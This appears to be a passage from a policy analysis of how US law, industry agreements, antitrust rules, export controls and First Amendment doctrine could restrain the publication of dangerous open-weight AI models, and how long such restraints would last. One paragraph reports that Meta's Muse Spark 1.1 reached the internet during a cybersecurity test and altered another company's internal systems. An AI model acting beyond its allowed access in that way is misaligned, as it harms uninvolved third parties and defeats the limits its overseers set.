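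The value of a one-to-four-month gap depends on what people do with it. AISI calls it a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems. A software company might find and fix hundreds of flaws in three months. But a health ministry could not develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown virus in that time, so the gap would help much less against a biological weapon.

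### What American law can reach

A US law can bind model-sharing sites and cloud companies as well as developers, and it can forbid businesses from building a banned model into their products. An industry agreement can bind these companies only if they sign it or accept its terms as customers.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in Tech Policy Press that outlawing a dangerous model would push it underground, and ordinary companies would not use it. He also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposite view and thinks a ban would stop only legitimate users because copies spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach offshore facilities or foreign companies and customers.

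Both can be right, depending on the danger. If 1,000 people would misuse a model offered on an American site, and a ban deterred 95% of them, 50 would remain. The ban would prevent most of the harm if the misuse were online fraud, but 50 people would be far too many if they were trying to start a pandemic.

Hosting restrictions will also work better against models that are too large for most people to run on their own computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each, and most people would have to rent the equipment to run it. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open, whose 816 billion weights take up about 408 gigabytes at the same compression, as able to run on Apple desktop computers. Someone who owns those computers and has downloaded the weights no longer needs a cloud company.

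Downloaded weights can also spread without any company's help. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had made them available to anyone through BitTorrent, a system in which users send files directly to one another.

A law could cover foreign developers too, but enforcing it would be difficult. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for violating an emergency order is $10 million a day, so 11 days of fines would exceed Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI put at $105 million. But an American court can seize only what a company keeps in the United States or in a country that will enforce the judgment. Export controls, which officials used against Anthropic, restrict what leaves the United States and do little about weights that arrive from China.

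Access to the American market may be a better source of pressure. MacCarthy proposes requiring every developer, foreign or domestic, to follow US safety rules before selling there. Moonshot would have a reason to comply because it sells access to its models as well as publishing them, but a developer that gave its weights away and had no American customers would not.

### Could signatories cut outsiders off?

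Signatories might try to stop outsiders themselves instead of waiting for Congress. They could refuse to host an outsider's weights, to rent it computers, or to do business with anyone who did either.

American antitrust law generally lets a firm acting alone choose whom it deals with, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. A model-sharing site can therefore usually ban dangerous models in its terms, and a cloud company can usually turn away a customer it considers reckless.

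A joint refusal is much riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused to approve its ceramic burner, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The association said its tests checked safety and durability, but the manufacturer alleged that they were arbitrary and that its competitors helped to run them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, would amount to an illegal boycott.

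An agreement among cloud companies to deny computing power to a developer whose model failed an industry test would closely resemble the gas burner case. The developer would depend on computing power as the burner depended on gas, and competitors might again have helped design the test.

Courts have since become more willing to consider justifications for boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule mainly to boycotts by companies that have market power or control something their competitors need. That limit offers little protection here, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the world's cloud business, and a developer of very large models could struggle if all three refused to serve it.

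All three also develop their own AI models. Amazon's position would be especially awkward because it would be refusing to host other developers' weights while publishing Ergo, so even a sincere refusal would look like an attempt to help its own model.

The gap in the Schiff–Banks bill's ban on boycotts might make such a refusal lawful, but the exemption would protect the companies only from American antitrust law. An outsider in Paris could complain to the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's own ban on anticompetitive agreements and is not bound by an exemption passed by Congress.

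If the government orders all hosts to remove a model, much of this legal risk disappears, because under *Fisher* companies that obey the same rule have not conspired. The order would also bind small hosts outside the agreement. Foreign hosts would remain available either way, and some belong to the developers themselves. Alibaba, for example, runs both a large cloud business and ModelScope, a model-sharing site similar to Hugging Face.

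### Small developers, academics and people who fine-tune

A threshold based on computing power exempts nearly every university and small company. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, which few academic laboratories could pay.

The same threshold misses people who make an existing model more dangerous. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters at a time, so fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one 40-millionth of the threshold. If a law counted only the fine-tuning, anyone could fine-tune a powerful model without becoming a regulated developer. Counting the original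 training as well might give a student who adapted the model to translate poetry the same duties as the company that built it.

A rule could avoid both results if it depended on the purpose of the fine-tuning. It could let people publish most adapted models but forbid them to publish any that were trained to assist with weapons or had their refusals removed. Enforcement would fall mainly on the hosting sites, since the people who upload such models are often anonymous.

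An agreement among developers does not directly bind people who fine-tune their models. Signatories can attach license terms to weights below the threshold and sue anyone who breaks them, but the threat of a lawsuit will not deter someone they cannot identify. Withholding the original weights works better because it leaves nothing to fine-tune, but for the same reason it affects harmless users most.

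Researchers would lose access to withheld weights under either a mandate or an industry agreement, whether or not anyone consulted them. AISI notes that some of its safety research depends on published weights. A mandate could require developers to share a withheld model's weights with vetted researchers, and an official would decide who qualifies. Under an agreement, the companies would decide, and they might delay access for researchers whose work had embarrassed them.

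### The exemption for open models in federal testing

The voluntary framework that the White House finished in August 2026 left out open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall. According to MacCarthy, the exemption apparently covered Chinese models used by American businesses as well as models from Meta and the American start-up Reflection AI.

He traces it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were trying to prevent something else, restrictions on Chinese open models that some officials wanted in retaliation for alleged distillation. He thinks they were right to oppose a ban but went too far, because a developer's decision to publish should not excuse it from reducing risks.

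MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by an outside testing company let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and apparently did so in October as Muse Spark Open. Under the August exemption, the later version could skip the review because Meta was publishing its weights, even though that made it harder to control.

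The exemption could also encourage developers to publish weights. A developer that expects a review to delay its launch by 30 days can avoid the delay by publishing the weights. This effect is probably small while the review is voluntary, but it would be much larger if Congress copied the exemption into a mandatory system.

Government testers have examined open models anyway. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, about a week before Moonshot was due to publish that model's weights. One test measured how often the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Moonshot again left a gap with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 23, 12 days before publishing the weights. Officials can therefore sometimes test a foreign model before people can download it. If the results alarm them, they can warn defenders and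 ask the developer to wait, but they cannot force a delay.

Legislation before Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would go further and have the government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only if they deliver open models that meet set standards for performance and safety. Such a promise could attract open-weight developers who would never sign an agreement among their closed competitors, but it would help limit dangerous releases only if the safety standard ruled out models that become dangerous once someone removes their safeguards.

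Hedlin also thinks China would take a proposal for joint limits more seriously if the United States had advanced open models of its own to restrict. Otherwise, Chinese officials could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to damage their industry.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with outsiders for longer than AI developers have. Customers send a genetic sequence online and receive the DNA by mail, so a careless company could supply part of a dangerous virus. In 2009, five leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Without an antitrust exemption, its members agreed to check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and verify their customers' identities.

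By its own estimate, the consortium grew to include companies with roughly 80% of the world's capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary agreement, but a buyer with bad intentions would look for a company outside it. Those companies could also charge less or deliver sooner, because screening costs money and takes experts' time.

The government followed slowly. The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024, the White House announced a stronger rule that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. It was due to take effect in spring 2025. That May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

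Screening was also unreliable among the companies that had promised it. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's approval. They reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that 36 of 38 suppliers filled the orders. Some of those suppliers were consortium members, so recruiting every supplier into the consortium would not have stopped the shipments.

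A DNA company in the consortium loses only a few suspicious orders, while an agreement on weights would require open-weight developers such as Meta or Moonshot to give up publishing a flagship model. AI developers would therefore probably join in smaller numbers. The outsiders would also matter more, because a single release of weights supplies everyone who can get a copy, whereas a DNA company has to make and ship every new order and can refuse each one.

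The 2024 rule is a more promising model than the consortium because it worked through buyers. A supplier that had never joined the consortium, including a foreign one, would have had to screen its orders to keep American researchers as customers. The federal government could similarly refuse to buy AI services from any developer that published weights above the capability threshold. This would put pressure on Amazon, which sells a great deal to the government, but it would have very little effect on Moonshot.

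## Whether the restraint lasts

Any restraint on model weights can end early. An administration can withdraw a purchasing rule like the one for DNA suppliers, Congress can repeal a law, a judge can suspend it, and a company can leave an agreement. Even a one-day lapse matters, because a developer can use it to release a model that nobody can recall. Most other safety rules can survive a short gap. If a limit on a food additive lapses for a week, for example, shops may sell some bad food, but inspectors can recall whatever is left.

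The restraint has to hold without a break. A law in force for 99% of the year still leaves more than three days in which weights can be released, and a developer with a finished model can prepare the upload in advance.

The restraint on any one model doesn't have to last forever, because withholding it achieves little once a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous one. But developers keep building more capable models, and the law or agreement has to be in force for each of them.

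### Reversals in Washington

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A president can issue or revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress, so the June 2026 order behind the White House's voluntary testing framework could be revoked the same way.

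The federal rule on model weights lasted only four months, though a formal regulation usually takes longer to undo. The Commerce Department issued it in the last week of Biden's term as part of a larger export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Trump at first left the rule in place, and Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* criticized him for letting it take effect despite his promise to remove barriers to American AI. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

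Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from June 2026, treats it as rescinded. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes only a policy of not enforcing it. The difference matters little to a company deciding whether to comply, but if the rule is unenforced rather than rescinded, a later administration could revive it without writing a new one.

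The rule would not have stopped anyone from publishing weights, because it did not cover open-weight models. A company might have needed a license to send its weights to a foreign customer, but it could have posted them publicly without one. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the department had decided that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish without a license outweighed the risks.

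Policy can also change under the same president. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Ten months later, the same administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's closed models, then lifted them within three weeks. Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. In August 2026, the White House left open models out of its testing framework. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* described this as a possible sign that officials wanted more American open models.

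A statute is harder to reverse. Repeal takes a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a general limit on releasing models would need a statute anyway, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize such important decisions.

### Whether weights are speech

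A court could end a mandate much faster than Congress could. A developer could argue that publishing weights is a form of speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. If a judge suspended the law while considering the case, the developer could publish immediately. The government might win on appeal a year later, but by then the weights would have been widely copied.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it, and the department refused. Bernstein sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in his favor. It held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas to one another. The court expressly declined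 to decide whether the same was true of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

That decision no longer has legal force, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then settled (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). But other courts adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court held that it also protects a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted what the code did, not any idea it expressed.

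Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights are much more like object code than source code, which a programmer can read and understand. Even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of weights, and people share them mainly so that computers can run them. He generally supports open-source models, so he is not arguing for the result he would prefer.

The best objection to the view that weights are not speech is that researchers learn from weights by studying them with software, much as they learn from other scientific data. Rozenshtein answers that this is not the main use of weights. He also borrows an argument from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to learn how a padlock works is to take it apart. If things counted as speech because people could learn about them by studying them, the First Amendment would protect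 padlocks and even bank robberies.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, a court would have to consider the message, though the government could still win. Users might also have a right to run a model even if its weights are not speech, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read its object code. But most people use models through a company's servers and do not need the weights.

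Other writers disagree. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech," which would make most restrictions on them very hard to defend. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes further and treats it as settled law that courts must apply strict review to any limit on publishing code. That overstates the precedents, since the court in *Corley* accepted that the program was speech and still ruled for the government's side under a more lenient test. In late October, Vagle (2026) wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it was still unclear whether weights are speech, but advised Congress to build First Amendment protections into any licensing law anyway.

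### Writing a mandate that survives in court

If weights are speech, an order not to publish them is a "prior restraint," which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. American courts almost never allow such orders. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. Mark and Scher say the standard from that case requires the government to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

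In 1979, the government won a federal court order that stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order was still in force about six months later, but it bound only the magazine. A small newspaper then published a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

Courts tolerate licensing systems more than outright bans. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing system for speech normally needs. Two of the proposals already discussed would meet them to different degrees.

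| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act emergency order (July) | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear standard** | Defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage | Similar definition |
| **Prompt decision** | Provisional order ends after 45 days at most | Model stays available until a court rules |
| **Access to a court** | Immediately for constitutional claims, otherwise after a final order | Before any order |
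| **Government must justify the restriction** | Secretary makes a finding, then the developer has to show that it was unlawful | Government has to persuade the court |

The features of Anthropic's draft that critics called weak would also make it easier to defend under the First Amendment. Congress could get some of the same legal protection without leaving a dangerous model available. For example, it could let the Commerce Secretary block a release immediately but require the government to justify the order to a judge within two weeks. A full licensing law, such as Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also need a firm deadline for decisions, because otherwise the regulator could block a release by never deciding.

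A court might also object that a test for dangerous answers restricts speech because of its content. The government would then have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organizations, think a limit aimed at biological weapons could pass. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher are less sure that judges would accept the more speculative danger of people losing control of AI. A narrow capability threshold would therefore probably hold up better in court than a broad one.

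An agreement between companies avoids most First Amendment challenges, because the amendment restrains the government and not private parties. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a newspaper from liability for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. It probably wouldn't protect a developer that broke a promise not to publish its weights either. The developer would have a stronger argument if officials had pressured it into signing.

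### Export controls and published weights

Without a new statute, officials would probably turn again to export controls, which work well on a file that a company keeps private. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as releasing technology, while letting them use a model over the internet may not. A company called Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the government's controls on Anthropic's models several days before the government lifted those controls.

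But the export rules generally stop applying once material is public. According to a separate article in Lawfare, the two main sets of US export rules both exclude published information that is generally available, which a company's confidential information usually is not. Weights on a private server are not generally available either, but a developer can make them so by posting them for everyone to download.

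The Commerce Department wrote its own exclusion for published material, so in principle it could write an exception for dangerous weights. It would have less freedom under the president's emergency sanctions powers, because the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed to protect the free exchange of ideas, bars using them against "informational materials." Legion Legaltech has argued that Anthropic's model and its answers are informational materials, and a court that agreed would probably have to treat published weights the same way.

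Export controls can do little about model weights once they are published. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* suggests that open models have escaped licensing partly because nobody can contain their spread. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks the controls can still reduce the danger, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because a company cannot copy them as it would a file.

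### An antitrust exemption that keeps expiring

An antitrust-exempt agreement also depends on Congress, which must keep the exemption in force. Congress can fail to do so even when almost nobody opposes the exemption, as happened with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the precedent that supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill cite.

Congress did not renew the 2015 act before it expired on September 30, 2025. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Congress has passed three short extensions, the latest of which runs to December 11, 2026. The act was in force for about 90% of the 14 months after its original expiry date, which would be a poor record for a limit on weights.

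Both parties support a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he and the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, have talked several times without progress. Supporters have turned to the annual defense bill, which the sponsors of the AI exemption also tried. MeriTalk reported that the previous year's defense bill left the renewal out. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November 2026 to use this year's bill to extend the protections through 2035.

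The lapses seem to have done limited damage. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned that companies faced more legal risk without the act, especially when they shared information with each other. But Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange information about hackers, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change." He did think the uncertainty might have discouraged new companies from joining.

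Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February 2026 extension as retroactive to the law's original expiry date. This helps a company that kept sharing information during the gap and now fears a lawsuit, but a retroactive extension would not undo a developer's release of model weights during a similar gap.

A lapse in the antitrust exemption would also disrupt an agreement to withhold weights more than an agreement to share warnings about hackers. Companies that share warnings usually want to continue, and much of what they do is probably legal without an exemption. But a developer that regrets its promise to withhold weights could challenge the contract as illegal once the exemption lapsed. The other signatories might then have to suspend the agreement to protect themselves, even if they all wanted to keep it.

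The Schiff–Banks bill avoids this problem because it has no expiry date. If Congress added one, it could protect agreements that companies had already signed until they ran out.

### When a signatory wants to leave

A company can legally change its own policy at any time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Anthropic kept its offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did too.

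A contract makes such a change more expensive. But if the penalty is too small, or a court will not enforce it, each developer has to decide whether keeping its promise is still worthwhile. Game theory gives a condition for this when the same developers face the same choice repeatedly, for example with each new generation of models. Let

- *R* be what a developer gets in each round while everyone withholds;
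- *T* be what it gets in the round when it publishes and the other does not;
- *P* be what it gets in each later round, when both publish;
- *δ* be the value it puts on a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now.

If the developer keeps its promise forever, it gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) today. If it publishes now, it gets *T* once and *P* from then on, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

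*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

In the payoff table, *R* is 0, *T* is 1 and *P* is −3, so *δ* has to be at least 1/4. Almost any company that expects to be in business next year would meet that condition. If publishing alone took 9 from the rival instead of 3, *T* would rise to 7 and *δ* would have to be at least 0.7.

Doubts about the law reduce *δ*. If a developer values the next round at 90% of the present one but sees only a 75% chance that the exemption will survive until then, its *δ* falls to 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and it publishes. The agreement then collapses even if the exemption is never repealed. A known expiry date is even worse in this model, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, or therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. An enforceable penalty above 2 in the original table, or above 8 when *T* is 7, would prevent this.

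The model probably overstates how easy cooperation is. It assumes that if one developer breaks the agreement, the other will retaliate by publishing its own weights. A company that earns billions by selling access would be reluctant to give away its best AI model, and doing so would endanger the public a second time. It would more likely sue or stop sharing safety information with the violator. If that hurts the violator less than open competition would, *P* is higher and the promise is harder to sustain.

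### The odds over one year and five

A simple calculation can compare how long the two kinds of restraint might last. Suppose an industry agreement has five signatories, each with a 95% chance of staying in any given year, and a government mandate has a 20% chance of repeal each year. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every departure and every year is independent of the others.

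If each of the five signatories has a 95% chance of staying in the agreement each year, the chance that all five stay is 0.95⁵, or 77%, for one year and 0.95²⁵, or 28%, for five years. The mandate has an 80% chance of surviving one year and a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of surviving five. The agreement is slightly less likely to last, even though each company is much less likely to leave in a given year than Congress is to end the mandate, because any one of the five can end the agreement by leaving.

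But the agreement also depends on its antitrust exemption. If Congress were as likely to repeal the exemption as it is to repeal the mandate, the agreement's chance of lasting five years would fall to 9%.

| | Survives one year | Survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement, if the exemption is safe** | 77% | 28% |
| **Agreement, if the exemption has a 20% yearly chance of repeal** | 62% | 9% |
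| **Mandate** | 80% | 33% |
| **At least one of the two, if the exemption is safe** | 95% | 51% |

Small changes in these assumptions can reverse which approach is more likely to last. If each of five signatories had a 97% chance of staying each year, the agreement would have a 47% chance of lasting five years, well above the mandate's. With ten signatories at 95%, the chance would be only 8%. Recruiting more developers closes gaps in coverage but adds more companies that might leave.

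It is also unrealistic to assume that the companies decide independently, because one event, such as the release of a strong foreign model, might persuade several signatories to leave at once. For a given yearly risk per company, grouped exits make it more likely that all of them stay in other years. If the five always stayed or left together, the agreement would have a 77% chance of lasting five years. The risk of repeal also varies over time, rising when control of Congress or the White House changes.

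The table shows how long each restraint might last, not how likely a dangerous release is. A developer that leaves an industry agreement might still keep its weights private, and so might every developer after a government mandate is repealed.

### Hostile officials and companies that lose interest

An agreement could outlast a hostile administration if the exemption survived, but officials would have several ways to weaken it. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the attorney general can seek an injunction by arguing that an agreement increases security risks overall. An administration that wanted more American open models could claim that withholding them pushes users toward Chinese ones. Even if the claim failed, the signatories would have to defend their motives in court. Officials could also tempt companies to leave the agreement. If the government paid developers billions of dollars for open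 models, as Hedlin proposes, signatories could compete for the money by publishing their weights.

No administration has an obvious power to make a company publish its weights, so Anthropic or OpenAI could keep its best models private whatever happened to the agreement. The signatories most likely to give in to pressure to publish would be those that had published weights before, and their promises do the most to limit releases.

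Unlike an industry agreement, a mandate binds developers even after they stop caring about the danger. They may lobby for repeal, but they cannot withdraw. Its weakness is that it depends on officials to apply it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final emergency order ends unless the Commerce Secretary renews it every 90 days. If each renewal had a 95% chance, an order would have an 81% chance of lasting through four renewals, or about a year, and a 36% chance of lasting through 20, or about five years. A Secretary who wanted the weights released could let the order expire without persuading Congress.

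Congress could change that default for the most dangerous models by keeping a restriction in place until the Secretary finds that it is no longer needed. To end it, the Secretary would have to issue a decision with reasons that a court could review. Congress could also write the mandate itself without an expiry date. Paul has been able to block a popular renewal because the 2015 act expires unless Congress renews it. If a mandate had no expiry date, a senator in his position could block only its repeal.
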